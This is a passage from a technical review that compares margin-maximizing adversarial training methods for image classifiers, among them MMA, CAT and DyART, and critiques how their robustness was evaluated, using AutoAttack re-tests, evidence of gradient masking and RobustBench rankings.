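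The average over budgets suits MMA's objective, because the area under the curve of robust accuracy is the average margin. Joining the nine measured points with straight lines gives an average margin of about 8.1/255 for PGD-8, 8.8/255 for PGD-16 and 8.8/255 to 8.9/255 for MMA-32. Since these figures come from attacks, the true averages may be lower. MMA-32 matched PGD-16's average with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. Ding and colleagues also chose which saved version of each network to use by its average margin on validation images, measured with MMA's own boundary search, which suits MMA better than it suits methods built for one budget.

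TRADES had a higher average than either MMA run and was nearly 6 points more accurate at 8/255. MMA-32 led only at 16/255 and above, by less than 2 points. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so differences in architecture or training schedule may explain part of its lead.

### The collapse at large budgets

PGD-24 learned nothing useful with a fixed budget of 24/255, reaching 10.90% accuracy on clean images and 10.34% at a test budget of 8/255. With fixed budgets of 28/255 and 32/255, accuracy was exactly 10% at every test budget, the same as predicting one class for every CIFAR-10 image. Ding and colleagues avoided this failure by increasing the budget linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs. With a final budget of 24/255, accuracy rose to 58.36% on clean images and 41.13% at 8/255.

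The improvement from growing the budget is consistent with the theorem that training with a budget above an image's margin is guaranteed to raise only an upper bound on that margin. But starting with an easier task often helps optimization for other reasons, so the improvement doesn't establish that explanation. At a final budget of 8/255, growing the budget made almost no difference, and accuracy at 8/255 was 46.19% with it and 46.47% without it.

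On MNIST, training with a growing budget was enough to match MMA. Training at a fixed l-infinity budget of 0.45 collapsed to 11.35% accuracy, which is the share of the digit 1 in the test set. When the budget grew to 0.45 during training, the network had 87.28% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.4, compared with 85.24% and 84.83% for two MMA runs. Ding and colleagues conclude that this easier task does not require a separate budget for each example. On CIFAR-10, MMA did not collapse with a threshold of 32/255, so its advantage there is that it does not need a carefully chosen budget.

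The l2 experiments on CIFAR-10 had similar results, with a well-chosen fixed budget performing about as well as MMA. Two MMA runs with a threshold of 2.0 had clean accuracies of 84.22% and 85.16%, and accuracies of 45.66% and 44.44% at a perturbation length of 1.0. Fixed-budget training at 1.0 had a clean accuracy of 83.25%, and 46.08% at the same perturbation length.

### Signs of gradient masking in the MMA networks

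White-box PGD alone left the first MMA-32 network with 50.20% accuracy at 8/255, and adding the transferred examples lowered this to 47.18%. At 16/255 they lowered it from 30.01% to 18.91%, so over a third of the images that the network still classified correctly under the white-box attacks had an adversarial example within the budget. For PGD-8, the transferred examples changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points at either budget.

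This pattern is a warning sign of gradient masking, because an attack with full access to a network should succeed more often than one that uses examples computed on other networks. Ding and colleagues consider masking unlikely. They ran SPSA on the first 100 test images at 8/255. This attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby inputs, and it found no adversarial example for any image on which PGD had failed.

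One hundred images are too few to settle the matter. If 3% of all test images resisted PGD but not SPSA, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The transferred examples broke an additional 3.02% at this budget, so the check could have missed an effect of that size. It also did not cover 16/255, where the difference was much larger. Ding and colleagues put the lower, combined accuracies in their main table. Those are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the networks used for transfer were not designed to expose MMA's weaknesses.

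### Customized and instance-adaptive budgets

Cheng and colleagues reported the largest gain, using customized adversarial training (CAT). They tested wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using two attacks: twenty-step PGD, which raises the cross-entropy, and C&W, which raises the highest wrong-class score relative to the true-class score. CAT-CE trains with cross-entropy, and CAT-MIX adds a term based on the gap between these scores.

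| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed-budget training | 87.30% | 52.68% | 50.73% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 56.40% | 51.98% |
| IAAT | 91.34% | 48.53% | 56.80% |
| CAT-CE | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| CAT-MIX | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

Cheng and colleagues copied the figures for competing methods from earlier papers, whose attacks differed in the number of steps and restarts. IAAT, the instance-adaptive method of Balaji and colleagues, has 8 points higher accuracy under C&W than under PGD, while every other method with both figures does worse under C&W, so the two IAAT figures probably come from different settings. If the PGD figure is right, IAAT gained 4 points of clean accuracy over fixed-budget training and lost 4 points of robust accuracy, in line with its aim of a better balance between the two.

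CAT's results also give reason for doubt. Changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the C&W score gap lowered the accuracy of CAT-CE from 73.38% to 61.88%, so PGD on the cross-entropy had missed adversarial examples for at least 11% of the test images. Adding a similar term to the training loss then raised accuracy under C&W by almost 10 points and left accuracy under PGD nearly unchanged. The gain could reflect larger margins or training that had adapted to the second attack as well. CAT softens its labels, and Cheng and colleagues note that networks trained with softened labels tend to do better against PGD than against C&W.

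CAT's accuracy curve is another reason for caution. Its largest training budget was 8/255, or about 0.03, yet Cheng and colleagues describe its accuracy as quite flat at larger budgets, in tests that went up to 0.07. By contrast, PGD-8 in Ding and colleagues' experiment lost almost three quarters of its robust accuracy between 8/255 and 16/255. Accuracy would flatten at a high level if the attack had stopped finding new errors, although a real improvement could also slow the decline.

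Two further checks do not remove the doubt. On the smaller VGG-16 network, raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 500 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, but extra steps strengthen the attack little if the gradients are uninformative. On adversarial examples from an ordinarily trained network, CAT kept 88.66% accuracy and fixed-budget training kept 85.84%, close to its clean accuracy, so these examples hardly challenged either method. Ding and colleagues' transfer attacks were more effective partly because they included examples from other robust networks.

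### DyART under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues compared methods under AutoAttack, using the same architecture for each. On CIFAR-10 this was WRN-28-10, a wider version of Ding and colleagues' network. They trained for 200 epochs and used a running average of the weights instead of the final weights. They also used early stopping, which limits the loss of robustness on new images late in training, and based it on accuracy under twenty-step PGD on 1,024 validation images.

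Of the methods compared, MART treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones, and AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Neither sets an image's budget or weight according to its margin. All figures are percentages, and the spreads are from Xu and colleagues.

| Method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
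| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 ± 0.14 | 35.74 | 20.79 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 ± 0.19 | 36.65 | 21.59 |
| AWP | 84.27 | 70.82 | 53.92 ± 0.17 | 35.24 | 20.40 |
| Fixed-budget training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 ± 0.16 | 32.94 | 16.12 |
| MART | 83.37 | 70.19 | 52.91 ± 0.24 | 35.16 | 18.80 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96 | 69.11 | 50.14 ± 0.29 | 31.57 | 16.98 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 ± 0.33 | 26.45 | 13.78 |
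| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 ± 0.32 | 19.01 | 7.55 |

DyART and fixed-budget training had almost the same clean accuracy, but DyART was 1.49 points more accurate at 8/255 and 4.67 points more accurate at 16/255. The gain is modest for a training step that took more than twice as long, but it is more credible than CAT's 20-point gain because every network was tested against the same ensemble of attacks.

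MMA and GAIRAT did far worse than fixed-budget training. MMA had matched fixed-budget training at 8/255 in Ding and colleagues' experiment, but here it was 9 points behind. One likely reason is that AutoAttack found errors in the MMA network that PGD would have missed. The wider network, weight averaging and early stopping may also help fixed-budget training more than they help MMA. The experiment changed both the attack and the training recipe, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

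### Tuning for 8/255 and variation between runs

Xu and colleagues tuned for the highest accuracy at 8/255. This favours a method that can be set to concentrate on one budget over MMA, which tries to raise the average margin. But MMA had lower accuracy than fixed-budget training on clean images and at all five tested budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, so no weighting of those budgets would put it ahead. Changing d_max would probably not close the gap either, since thresholds of 20/255 and 32/255 gave Ding and colleagues nearly the same accuracy at 8/255.

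The choice of target affected DyART more. In the main comparison, it trailed TRADES at perturbation budgets of 12/255 and 16/255 because of the settings used. With the cutoff r₀ raised from 16/255 to 20/255 and α set to zero, DyART reached 38.47% accuracy at 12/255 and 24.80% at 16/255, against 36.65% and 21.59% for TRADES. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 54.82% and its clean accuracy was 82.23%, both within a percentage point of TRADES.

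DyART's lead of 0.41 points over TRADES at 8/255 is hard to interpret. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over three runs of each method, the lead is about three standard errors, which is borderline evidence with so few runs. The lead also equals only 41 of the 10,000 test images, and an accuracy near 54% on that many images has a sampling error of about 0.5 points. Comparing the methods on the same images reduces the sampling error of the difference, but the spread across training runs does not measure it.

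Variation between settings is just as large. Xu and colleagues report twelve settings of DyART for this architecture, with accuracies at 8/255 from 53.50% to 54.82%. Six of these exceed the TRADES figure and the rest fall below it, so DyART's lead depends on the setting. All twelve exceed fixed-budget training. DyART's clearest advantage over TRADES is in clean accuracy, where it was 2.63 points ahead in the main comparison, with spreads of about 0.3 or less.

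The ranking was similar when Xu and colleagues replaced batch normalization with group normalization. DyART then reached 50.03% at 8/255, TRADES 49.29%, fixed-budget training 46.27%, MMA 38.61% and GAIRAT 37.77%. DyART's wide leads over MMA and GAIRAT therefore appear with both types of normalization.

### Tiny-ImageNet and generated training data

Xu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. DyART had the highest clean accuracy, 49.71%, and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at all five budgets. At a budget of 8/255, it reached 18.02%, compared with 17.79% for MART, 16.76% for TRADES and 16.46% for fixed-budget training.

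The 0.23-point difference from MART is not much larger than the reported spreads of 0.18 and 0.15. Xu and colleagues again list twelve DyART settings, and only five exceed MART at 8/255. They chose competing methods for which suitable settings were already available, so DyART may have been tuned more for this architecture. Its 4.20-point lead over MART in clean accuracy is much larger than any of the spreads.

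In a final experiment, Xu and colleagues added 10 million images from a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training data and trained WRN-28-10 with DyART for 1,200 epochs. Clean accuracy was 93.69%, about 8 points higher than without the generated images, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 63.89%, about 9 points higher. They did not have enough computing power to tune the settings further.

This is by far the highest AutoAttack result in the paper, but Xu and colleagues did not run TRADES or fixed-budget training on the same images for the same number of epochs. The result therefore shows how much extra data and longer training improved DyART, but not whether DyART outperforms those methods under the same conditions. The improvement shrank at larger budgets, from 11.0 points at 4/255 to 6.6 at 12/255 and 2.1 at 16/255, so the extra images and training mostly helped examples whose margins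 had been well below DyART's cutoff of 16/255.

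## Re-testing the trained models with stronger attacks

Researchers usually chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own methods. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) instead introduced AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks with every setting fixed in advance, which Xu and colleagues later used for their comparison. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks, including three that Ding and colleagues had trained with MMA. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight.

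Such a drop measures how much the original test missed, so it can be small for a fragile network and large for a fairly robust one. The only exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had already attacked it with 180 restarts of PGD at 200 steps each, which left few new adversarial examples for AutoAttack to find.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its success depends heavily on that size. Croce and Hein's version, APGD, starts with steps of twice the budget, or 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size has stayed the same for a whole interval without any improvement on the best loss. After each halving, it resumes from the best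 point found so far. APGD thus explores the allowed region with large steps, then refines the result with smaller ones. AutoAttack runs APGD once on cross-entropy.

It also runs APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If f_(k) is the k-th highest score, the basic version is

DLR = −(f_y − max over j ≠ y of f_j) / (f_(1) − f_(3))

For scores of 7, 4 and 1 with the first class correct, this is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by ten gives −30/60, the same value, so the size of the scores cannot weaken the attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise one chosen wrong class t above the true class:

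targeted DLR = −(f_y − f_t) / (f_(1) − (f_(3) + f_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the original would fix the loss at −1 whenever t had the third-highest score. AutoAttack repeats this attack for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack that DyART uses in training, also runs against nine targets. It uses the gradients of the scores directly, so it is less sensitive to a loss with poor gradients.

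The last part, the Square attack, uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the network's scores toward a wrong class, for up to 5,000 tries. It can therefore find adversarial examples where gradients are zero or point the wrong way, although on most CIFAR-10 networks it is the weakest of the four attacks.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In Croce and Hein's tests, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Over the networks trained for l-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD on cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. APGD lowered this to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss. Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. The accuracy it left was always less than 12 points above the best attack's, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square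 and 89 for APGD on cross-entropy.

### Results for MMA and level-set training

The table gives accuracy in percent under each attack alone and under all four together. The fixed-budget networks are those of Mądry and colleagues. The budgets are 8/255 for the first two rows, 0.031 (about 7.9/255) for the third, an l2 length of 0.5 for the fourth, and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
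| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, MMA | 84.36 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 | 47.18 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed budget | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| CIFAR-10, level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA for l2 | 88.02 | 66.21 | 66.09 | 66.33 | 76.99 | 66.09 | 66.18 |
| MNIST, MMA | 98.95 | 94.58 | 94.62 | 95.37 | 91.42 | 91.40 | 92.59 |
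| MNIST, fixed budget | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| MNIST, level sets | 99.35 | 99.10 | 94.16 | 95.26 | 90.86 | 90.85 | 97.35 |

On CIFAR-10, MMA had tied with the fixed-budget network, but it fell 2.6 points behind under the stronger attacks. The comparison is not quite fair to MMA, because the fixed-budget network is deeper and more than twice as wide. Ding and colleagues' own fixed-budget network, PGD-8, had the same architecture as MMA and scored 46.47% in their tests, but Croce and Hein did not attack it. If it lost three points, as Mądry and colleagues' network did, it would also end up about two points ahead of MMA. Xu and colleagues later compared all methods on one architecture and found MMA further behind.

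### Large scores and vanishing gradients

The strangest result in the table is the 79.67% accuracy of level-set training under APGD on cross-entropy. In this method, Atzmon and colleagues train on the distance between the images and points on the decision boundary. APGD on cross-entropy changed the prediction for fewer than 2% of test images, while the full ensemble of attacks made the network misclassify half of the images it had classified correctly.

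The cause is the size of the scores. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the total probability of the wrong classes. For scores of 7, 4 and 1, this probability is about 0.05. Multiplying every score by ten reduces it to about 10⁻¹³, and multiplying by a hundred reduces it to about 10⁻¹³⁰. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, rounds 10⁻¹³⁰ to zero. l-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it still works when the gradient is tiny, but it can't move the input when the gradient is zero.

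Croce and Hein confirmed this by dividing the level-set network's scores by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which does not move the decision boundaries. For each divisor, they ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, using 1,000 test images. With the original scores, almost every component of the gradient was exactly zero, so PGD was useless. With the scores scaled down, the same attack estimated robustness far more accurately.

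Training on distances probably helps to produce such large scores. Enlarging the scores doesn't move any boundary point, so a loss that depends only on the positions of these points does nothing to keep the scores small. Atzmon and colleagues had published an accuracy of 43.17%, only 2.95 points above AutoAttack's result, so their evaluation must have avoided most of the problem. Testing with cross-entropy PGD alone would have made their network appear to be the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier.

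Correcting for the scale of the scores does not help against MMA. A cross-entropy attack left its CIFAR-10 network with 50.12% robust accuracy, and the untargeted DLR loss, which ignores that scale, left it with 50.26% even with five random restarts. Ding and colleagues had measured 50.20% with white-box PGD. The three attacks used different losses and step sizes and gave results within 0.14 points of each other, but all overestimated robust accuracy by more than eight points.

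### Attacks that head for the wrong class

Giving the attack a specific class to aim for lowered the figure to 41.74%. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, explain why this can matter. An untargeted attack starts in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which may lead toward a class whose boundary lies outside the budget. The attack then gets stuck, even though the boundary with another class lies within it.

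The earlier example with scores of 7, 4 and 1 shows the effect. The second class has a gradient norm of 60 and a boundary at 12.75/255, and the third has a norm of 300 and a boundary at 5.1/255. Suppose the network is linear and any pixel change that favours one of these classes counts against the other. Each class contributes to the cross-entropy gradient in proportion to its probability times its gradient norm, which is about 2.8 for the second class and 0.7 for the third, so the attack moves toward the second class. At the edge of the 8/255 budget, the true class still leads the second by 1.1, and the attack fails. An attack aimed at the third class succeeds after 5.1/255.

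A random start would hardly ever make the untargeted attack succeed here. PGD draws a separate random offset for each of the 3,072 values in the image, and these offsets almost cancel along the direction that separates the two classes. In this example, the average offset would have to be about twelve standard deviations from zero for the attack to turn toward the third class.

Targeting strengthens attacks against nearly all CIFAR-10 networks, but usually by less than it does against the MMA network. Under the DLR loss, it lowered accuracy by 8.52 points for MMA and 1.75 points for the fixed-budget network. With FAB, the reductions were 4.71 and 0.66 points. So for many images, the MMA network's closest boundary belongs to a class that an untargeted attack does not search for.

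MMA's training procedure may be partly responsible. It finds boundary points with untargeted PGD. In the example above, it would record a margin of 12.75/255 and train at the boundary with the second class, leaving the boundary with the third class only 5.1/255 away. Fixed-budget training uses the same kind of attack, so this cannot be the whole explanation. But in MMA the attack also determines the size of the perturbation, so misidentifying the closest class also produces the wrong budget. The re-test does not separate these effects.

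It explains why transferred examples succeeded where Ding and colleagues' white-box PGD had failed, since those examples did not depend on the initial direction of the MMA network's own gradient. Like their SPSA check, the Square attack would not have revealed the problem, because it left accuracy at 55.53%, higher than any gradient-based attack did. The MMA network's gradients are informative, but they lead many attacks to the wrong class.

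### The l2 and MNIST networks

The MMA network for the l2 norm lost only 0.09 points. All three gradient-based attacks ended within 0.24 points of one another, and targeting improved the DLR attack by 0.44 points, the smallest gain among the five l2 networks on CIFAR-10. So training at estimated boundary points does not in itself hide adversarial examples. This fits the theory, whose formula for the margin's gradient covers the l2 norm but not the l-infinity norm.

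This supports only a limited conclusion. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss generally made little difference for l2 networks, and three of the other four lost only 0.36 to 1.16 points. An l2 perturbation of length 0.5 is also a weaker attack than an l-infinity perturbation of 8/255. Although the measurement was reliable, MMA's robust accuracy of 66.09% was the lowest of the five. However, the five networks had different architectures.

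On MNIST, MMA lost 1.19 points and stayed 2.9 ahead of the fixed-budget network. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, almost entirely determined this result, lowering accuracy by over three points more than the best gradient-based attack. When a gradient-free attack beats gradient-based ones, the network's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. But MMA is not the cause, because the fixed-budget MNIST network and most of the others that Croce and Hein tested show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues had also found that fixed-budget training could match MMA on MNIST if the budget grew during training, so MMA's lead over Mądry and colleagues' older network is weak evidence for per-example budgets.

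### What an adequate test contains

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote the standard checklist for testing defended networks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They stress that an ineffective defence could pass every item. Still, several items apply directly to the margin-maximizing methods and would have caught problems in the original evaluations of those methods.

They advise against relying on the one-step gradient-sign attack, which featured prominently in Elsayed and colleagues' evaluation, because training can easily mask the gradient at the starting point. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, as Yan and colleagues did with DeepFool, because a network can overfit to that attack. Running several near-copies of one attack, such as PGD and the iterated gradient-sign attack, adds little.

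A minimum-norm attack aimed at each wrong class in turn is the natural first test of a method that claims to enlarge distances. The tester should also run a fixed-budget attack at increasing budgets until the model misclassifies every image. Carlini and colleagues treat accuracy that stays high at very large budgets as a sign that the attack has failed, and the flat accuracy curve of customized adversarial training (CAT) raises this concern. The attack's loss should be insensitive to the scale of the model's scores. Otherwise, the tester should repeat the attack with the scores divided by several constants.

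Gradient-free and transfer attacks serve as controls and should succeed less often than white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-free and gradient-based attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack works. For transfer attacks, the substitute network should be as similar as possible to the one under test. For example, RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, lists a network that adds a differential-equation layer to an existing robust classifier. The network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding adversarial examples computed on the original classifier to the evaluation lowered this to 64.20%.

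The remaining requirement, an attack designed for the particular defence, is the hardest to standardize. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences. Nearly all of the original papers had included attacks meant to be adaptive. They still circumvented all thirteen defences, mostly with plain gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

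One of the thirteen defences resembles the methods that enlarge margins at hidden layers. Pang and colleagues trained a network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class and to predict the class with the nearest centre. The highest score was typically near 0 and all others near −200, which can make the gradients used by an attack vanish. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved the image's features directly toward the centre of each wrong class, which reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. They advise reconsidering the attack's loss whenever a defence changes the training loss, as every method based on linearized distances or boundary points does.

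The first attack to try on MMA is the targeted one in AutoAttack. DyART finds its training points with FAB, so AutoAttack's FAB component is not an independent test of it, but the other three attacks are. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed specifically against DyART.

### How much AutoAttack still misses

AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for a few networks a proven lower bound shows how loose it can be. An MNIST network by Zhang and colleagues had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a verifier proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust. A small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven lower bound of 32.24%. AutoAttack therefore overestimates the robust accuracy of these networks by at most 0.64 and 0.40 percentage points, respectively. However, both networks were trained to make such proofs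 possible, so AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

It failed badly on a network with discontinuous activation functions, where gradients carry little information. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50%, but more restarts, mainly of the Square attack, reduced it to 7.40%.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, newer attacks have lowered robust accuracy only slightly below what AutoAttack measures. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that maximizes the highest wrong-class probability minus the true-class probability. Combined with targeted APGD, it lowered AutoAttack's figures for ten leading CIFAR-10 networks by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time AutoAttack takes. Running 17 attacks together lowered them by 0.07 to 0.18 points for nine of the networks and by 0.99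 for the tenth, which mixes two classifiers.

None of the ten was an MMA, level-set or DyART network, and the new loss has a drawback for testing such methods because its gradient, a weighted sum of cross-entropy gradients, vanishes when the network is almost certain of the true class. On a network with scores as large as the level-set network's, it would fail as cross-entropy does. The scale-invariant loss is therefore still needed, even though it is slightly weaker on well-behaved networks.

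FAB now seems to add the least. When Xie and colleagues added it last to the other 16 attacks, it broke no further images on any of the ten networks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB from its evaluation on the grounds that it is much less effective on the networks it studies. FAB is still useful for research on margins because it returns a distance.

*Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated check for gradient masking that flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, though with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A masking detector does not contradict this, because gradient masking is not the only problem an attack can face. With the MMA network, for example, the problem was the choice of target, not a missing gradient.

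### Where margin methods rank now

RobustBench is meant to track real progress in a field with thousands of papers and many overestimated results. It ranks networks by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy, which is AutoAttack's figure unless a stronger attack has lowered it. The table shows selected entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as of April 2026. The entries for GAIRAT, TRADES and level sets were trained or tested with a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

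| Rank | Network | Clean | Robust | Architecture | Additional training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated |
| 18 | DyART | 93.69% | 63.89% | WRN-28-10 | 10 million generated |
| 35 | GAIRAT | 89.36% | 59.64% | WRN-28-10 | yes |
| 67 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | WRN-34-10 | none |
| 79 | Fixed budget (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | WRN-34-10 | none |
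| 84 | MMA | 84.36% | 41.44% | WRN-28-4 | none |
| 86 | Level sets | 81.30% | 40.22% | ResNet-18 | none |

The ranks reflect data and network size as much as training methods. The five highest entries all use 50 to 300 million generated images and very large networks. The closest comparison for DyART is the tenth entry, which uses the same architecture and 20 million generated images. Its robust accuracy is 67.31%, 3.4 points higher than DyART's, but its clean accuracy is 92.44%, 1.25 points lower. DyART ranks first among the four entries with 10 million generated images. Since the generated images and the length of training also differ, neither comparison isolates the effect of DyART's loss.

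GAIRAT's position is surprising, because Xu and colleagues measured only 38.16% for it. The leaderboard network had additional data, but that alone would hardly explain a gain of 21 points, so GAIRAT's robustness seems to depend strongly on the details of training. Weighting images by attack steps may contribute little, since the entry just below, by Carmon and colleagues, reaches 59.53% without it, using the same architecture and also additional data.

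CAT does not appear on the leaderboard. Its published accuracy of 73.38% under PGD would nearly equal today's first place, with no additional images and a much smaller network. Croce and Hein re-tested five networks with similar results, whose clean accuracies were 90% to 93% and whose published robust accuracies were 57% to 69%. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracies to between 27% and 37%. These results do not test CAT directly, but they make it likely that its 73.38% is a large overestimate.

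An adapted attack can change the ranking even among the top models. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the activation functions of an already trained network, raised the leading network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaces the new operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced it to 73.10%, below the network without the addition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still names MeanSparse as the most robust model because its comparison uses the AutoAttack figures.

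Bunzel mainly examines how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. The average drop is 7.9 points across the 41 CIFAR-10 networks whose exact architecture has a published result without adversarial training. DyART's leaderboard network is only 2.3 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for its architecture, but it was trained with 10 million generated images and the ordinary network was not. Bunzel's data also show that in July 2026, the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks for the l-infinity norm all dated from 2024 or earlier.

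## Experiments that change one component at a time

DyART and the linearized loss differ in how they find the distance, differentiate it and turn it into a loss, and in how training begins. Comparing the two whole methods can't show which of these differences matters, so Brooks and colleagues tried to find out by adding DyART's parts to the linearized loss. Ding and colleagues and Xu and colleagues ran smaller tests of this kind on their own methods.

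### From the linearized loss to DyART

Brooks and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older and smaller convolutional network than those in the main DyART experiments, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They applied the margin loss only at the input and left out DyART's weight averaging and generated images so that neither would affect the comparison. For each version, they searched over training settings and kept two networks, the one with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest accuracy against APGD attacks using the cross-entropy loss.

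The table shows the networks with the highest accuracy, in percent, under APGD attacks at 8/255. The weight is that of the margin term relative to cross-entropy.

| Training | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Linearized loss, weight 25 | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
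| With burn-in and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| With FAB distances | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With FAB distances and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| Full DyART, weight 1,000 | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Only full DyART has meaningful accuracy under AutoAttack. APGD on cross-entropy is one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the difference between the last two columns is the share of test images that only the other three could break. The difference is 0.28 percentage points for DyART and 49.13 points for the linearized loss with the exponential cost and the large weight.

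That last network would look excellent if APGD were the only attack used. Its accuracy under APGD was 49.26%, compared with 44.75% for Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

### Gains that only one attack shows

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in is a simple way to increase robustness and that penalizing small margins more heavily is very beneficial. Both conclusions rest on the APGD column. Brooks and colleagues also write that networks trained with any version of the linearized loss are more robust than the ordinary network, but soon afterwards they write that none of these versions improves robustness under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures should take precedence, because an image with a known adversarial example at 8/255 isn't robust at 8/255, even if other attacks missed it.

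Gradient masking is the most likely reason for the difference. The constant denominator in the linearized loss rewards larger scores, and large scores can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish, as in the level-set network of Atzmon and colleagues. A heavier margin term would strengthen the effect, which fits the jump from 26.78% to 49.26%. But Brooks and colleagues do not report the size of the scores or the result of each attack in AutoAttack. Repeating APGD with the scores divided by a constant would have been an easy way to test this explanation.

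Their way of choosing networks makes the problem worse. They stopped training early based on accuracy under 20-step PGD, then picked the network that did best under APGD. If a network can score well against these attacks by masking its gradients, this procedure favours the networks that mask them most.

The gain from burn-in is doubtful even under APGD. Burn-in raised accuracy from 14.29% to 27.64% for the networks picked by APGD accuracy, but only from 13.17% to 13.30% for those picked by clean accuracy. With one figure per configuration and no spread across random seeds, it is hard to say how much of the larger gain is due to luck in the search.

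The evidence for the exponential cost is even weaker. Brooks and colleagues credit it with a gain of 34.97 points over the plain linearized loss, but that comparison also adds burn-in and raises the weight from 25 to 1,000. Burn-in adds 13.35 points. Replacing the hinge with the exponential cost at the same weight then lowers accuracy by 0.86 points, and raising the weight adds 22.48.

The exponential cost should behave much like the hinge. With the settings Brooks and colleagues used in their DyART runs, it gives nearly equal weight to all margins below the cutoff. The main difference is that it ignores misclassified images. Brooks and colleagues thought a different weight was necessary because the values of the two costs differ by a factor of five or more, but training depends on the slopes, which are almost the same.

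No hinge run used a weight of 1,000. The search for the linearized loss covered only 10, 15, 20 and 25, and 25 worked best, so a larger weight might have done better still. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the benefit of the exponential cost from that of a heavier margin term. Under AutoAttack, there is almost no benefit.

The linearized loss may have changed the margins even though AutoAttack accuracy was zero. An image whose margin grows from 1/255 to 6/255 still counts as a failure at 8/255. Tests at 1/255 or 2/255 could have revealed such a gain, but Brooks and colleagues used only one perturbation budget. They also tested a simplified version of the method that considered only one wrong class and omitted hidden-layer margins.

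### Is it the margin gradient?

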